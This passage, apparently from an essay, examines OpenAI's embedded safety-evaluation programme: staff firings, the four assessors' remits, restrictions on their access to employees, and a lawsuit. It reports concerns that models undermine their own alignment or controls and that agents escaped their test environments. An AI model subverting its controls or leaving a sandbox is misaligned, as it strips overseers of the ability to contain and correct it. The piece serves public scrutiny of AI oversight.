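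In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, the firings, whatever the reason for them, may have discouraged the conversations that make embedded evaluators useful.

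On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Their tasks, as given by the organisations themselves and by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, are fairly specific:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
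| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's alignment evaluations miss |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. One of their questions is whether training itself rewards subversion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. A short assignment with a fixed question can test whether a particular monitor works, but it is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Routing failures like the one in May are usually problems of that kind.

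Access to staff matters most for such problems, and OpenAI restricts it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unapproved employee who wants to get around her managers therefore can't discuss a concern in depth with Apollo without the company's involvement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, adds that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

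OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and seek an official statement about something they have learned informally. The restrictions also have a plausible security purpose, since an engineer accused of spying on the company was arrested in October. But employees need a way to give anonymous warnings that doesn't begin with a request to the company. OpenAI could allow this and still limit which documents the assessors may take away.

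Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its reports will at least be able to tell whether it found nothing or was unable to look, a distinction missing from the summaries of Columbia's foam strike.

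None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear mechanisms for escalation. Escalation is needed for urgent incidents, which a quarterly report might not describe until three months later. For example, an evaluator who notices agents leaving a sandbox on a Friday evening needs the same emergency number as the staff, and the same default action if nobody answers.

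Courts can force companies to disclose what they don't volunteer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it announced its assessors. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had been escaping their test environment. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the case proceeds, Bonta's lawyers can ask for internal messages from May and June, including the Slack conversations the assessors cannot read.
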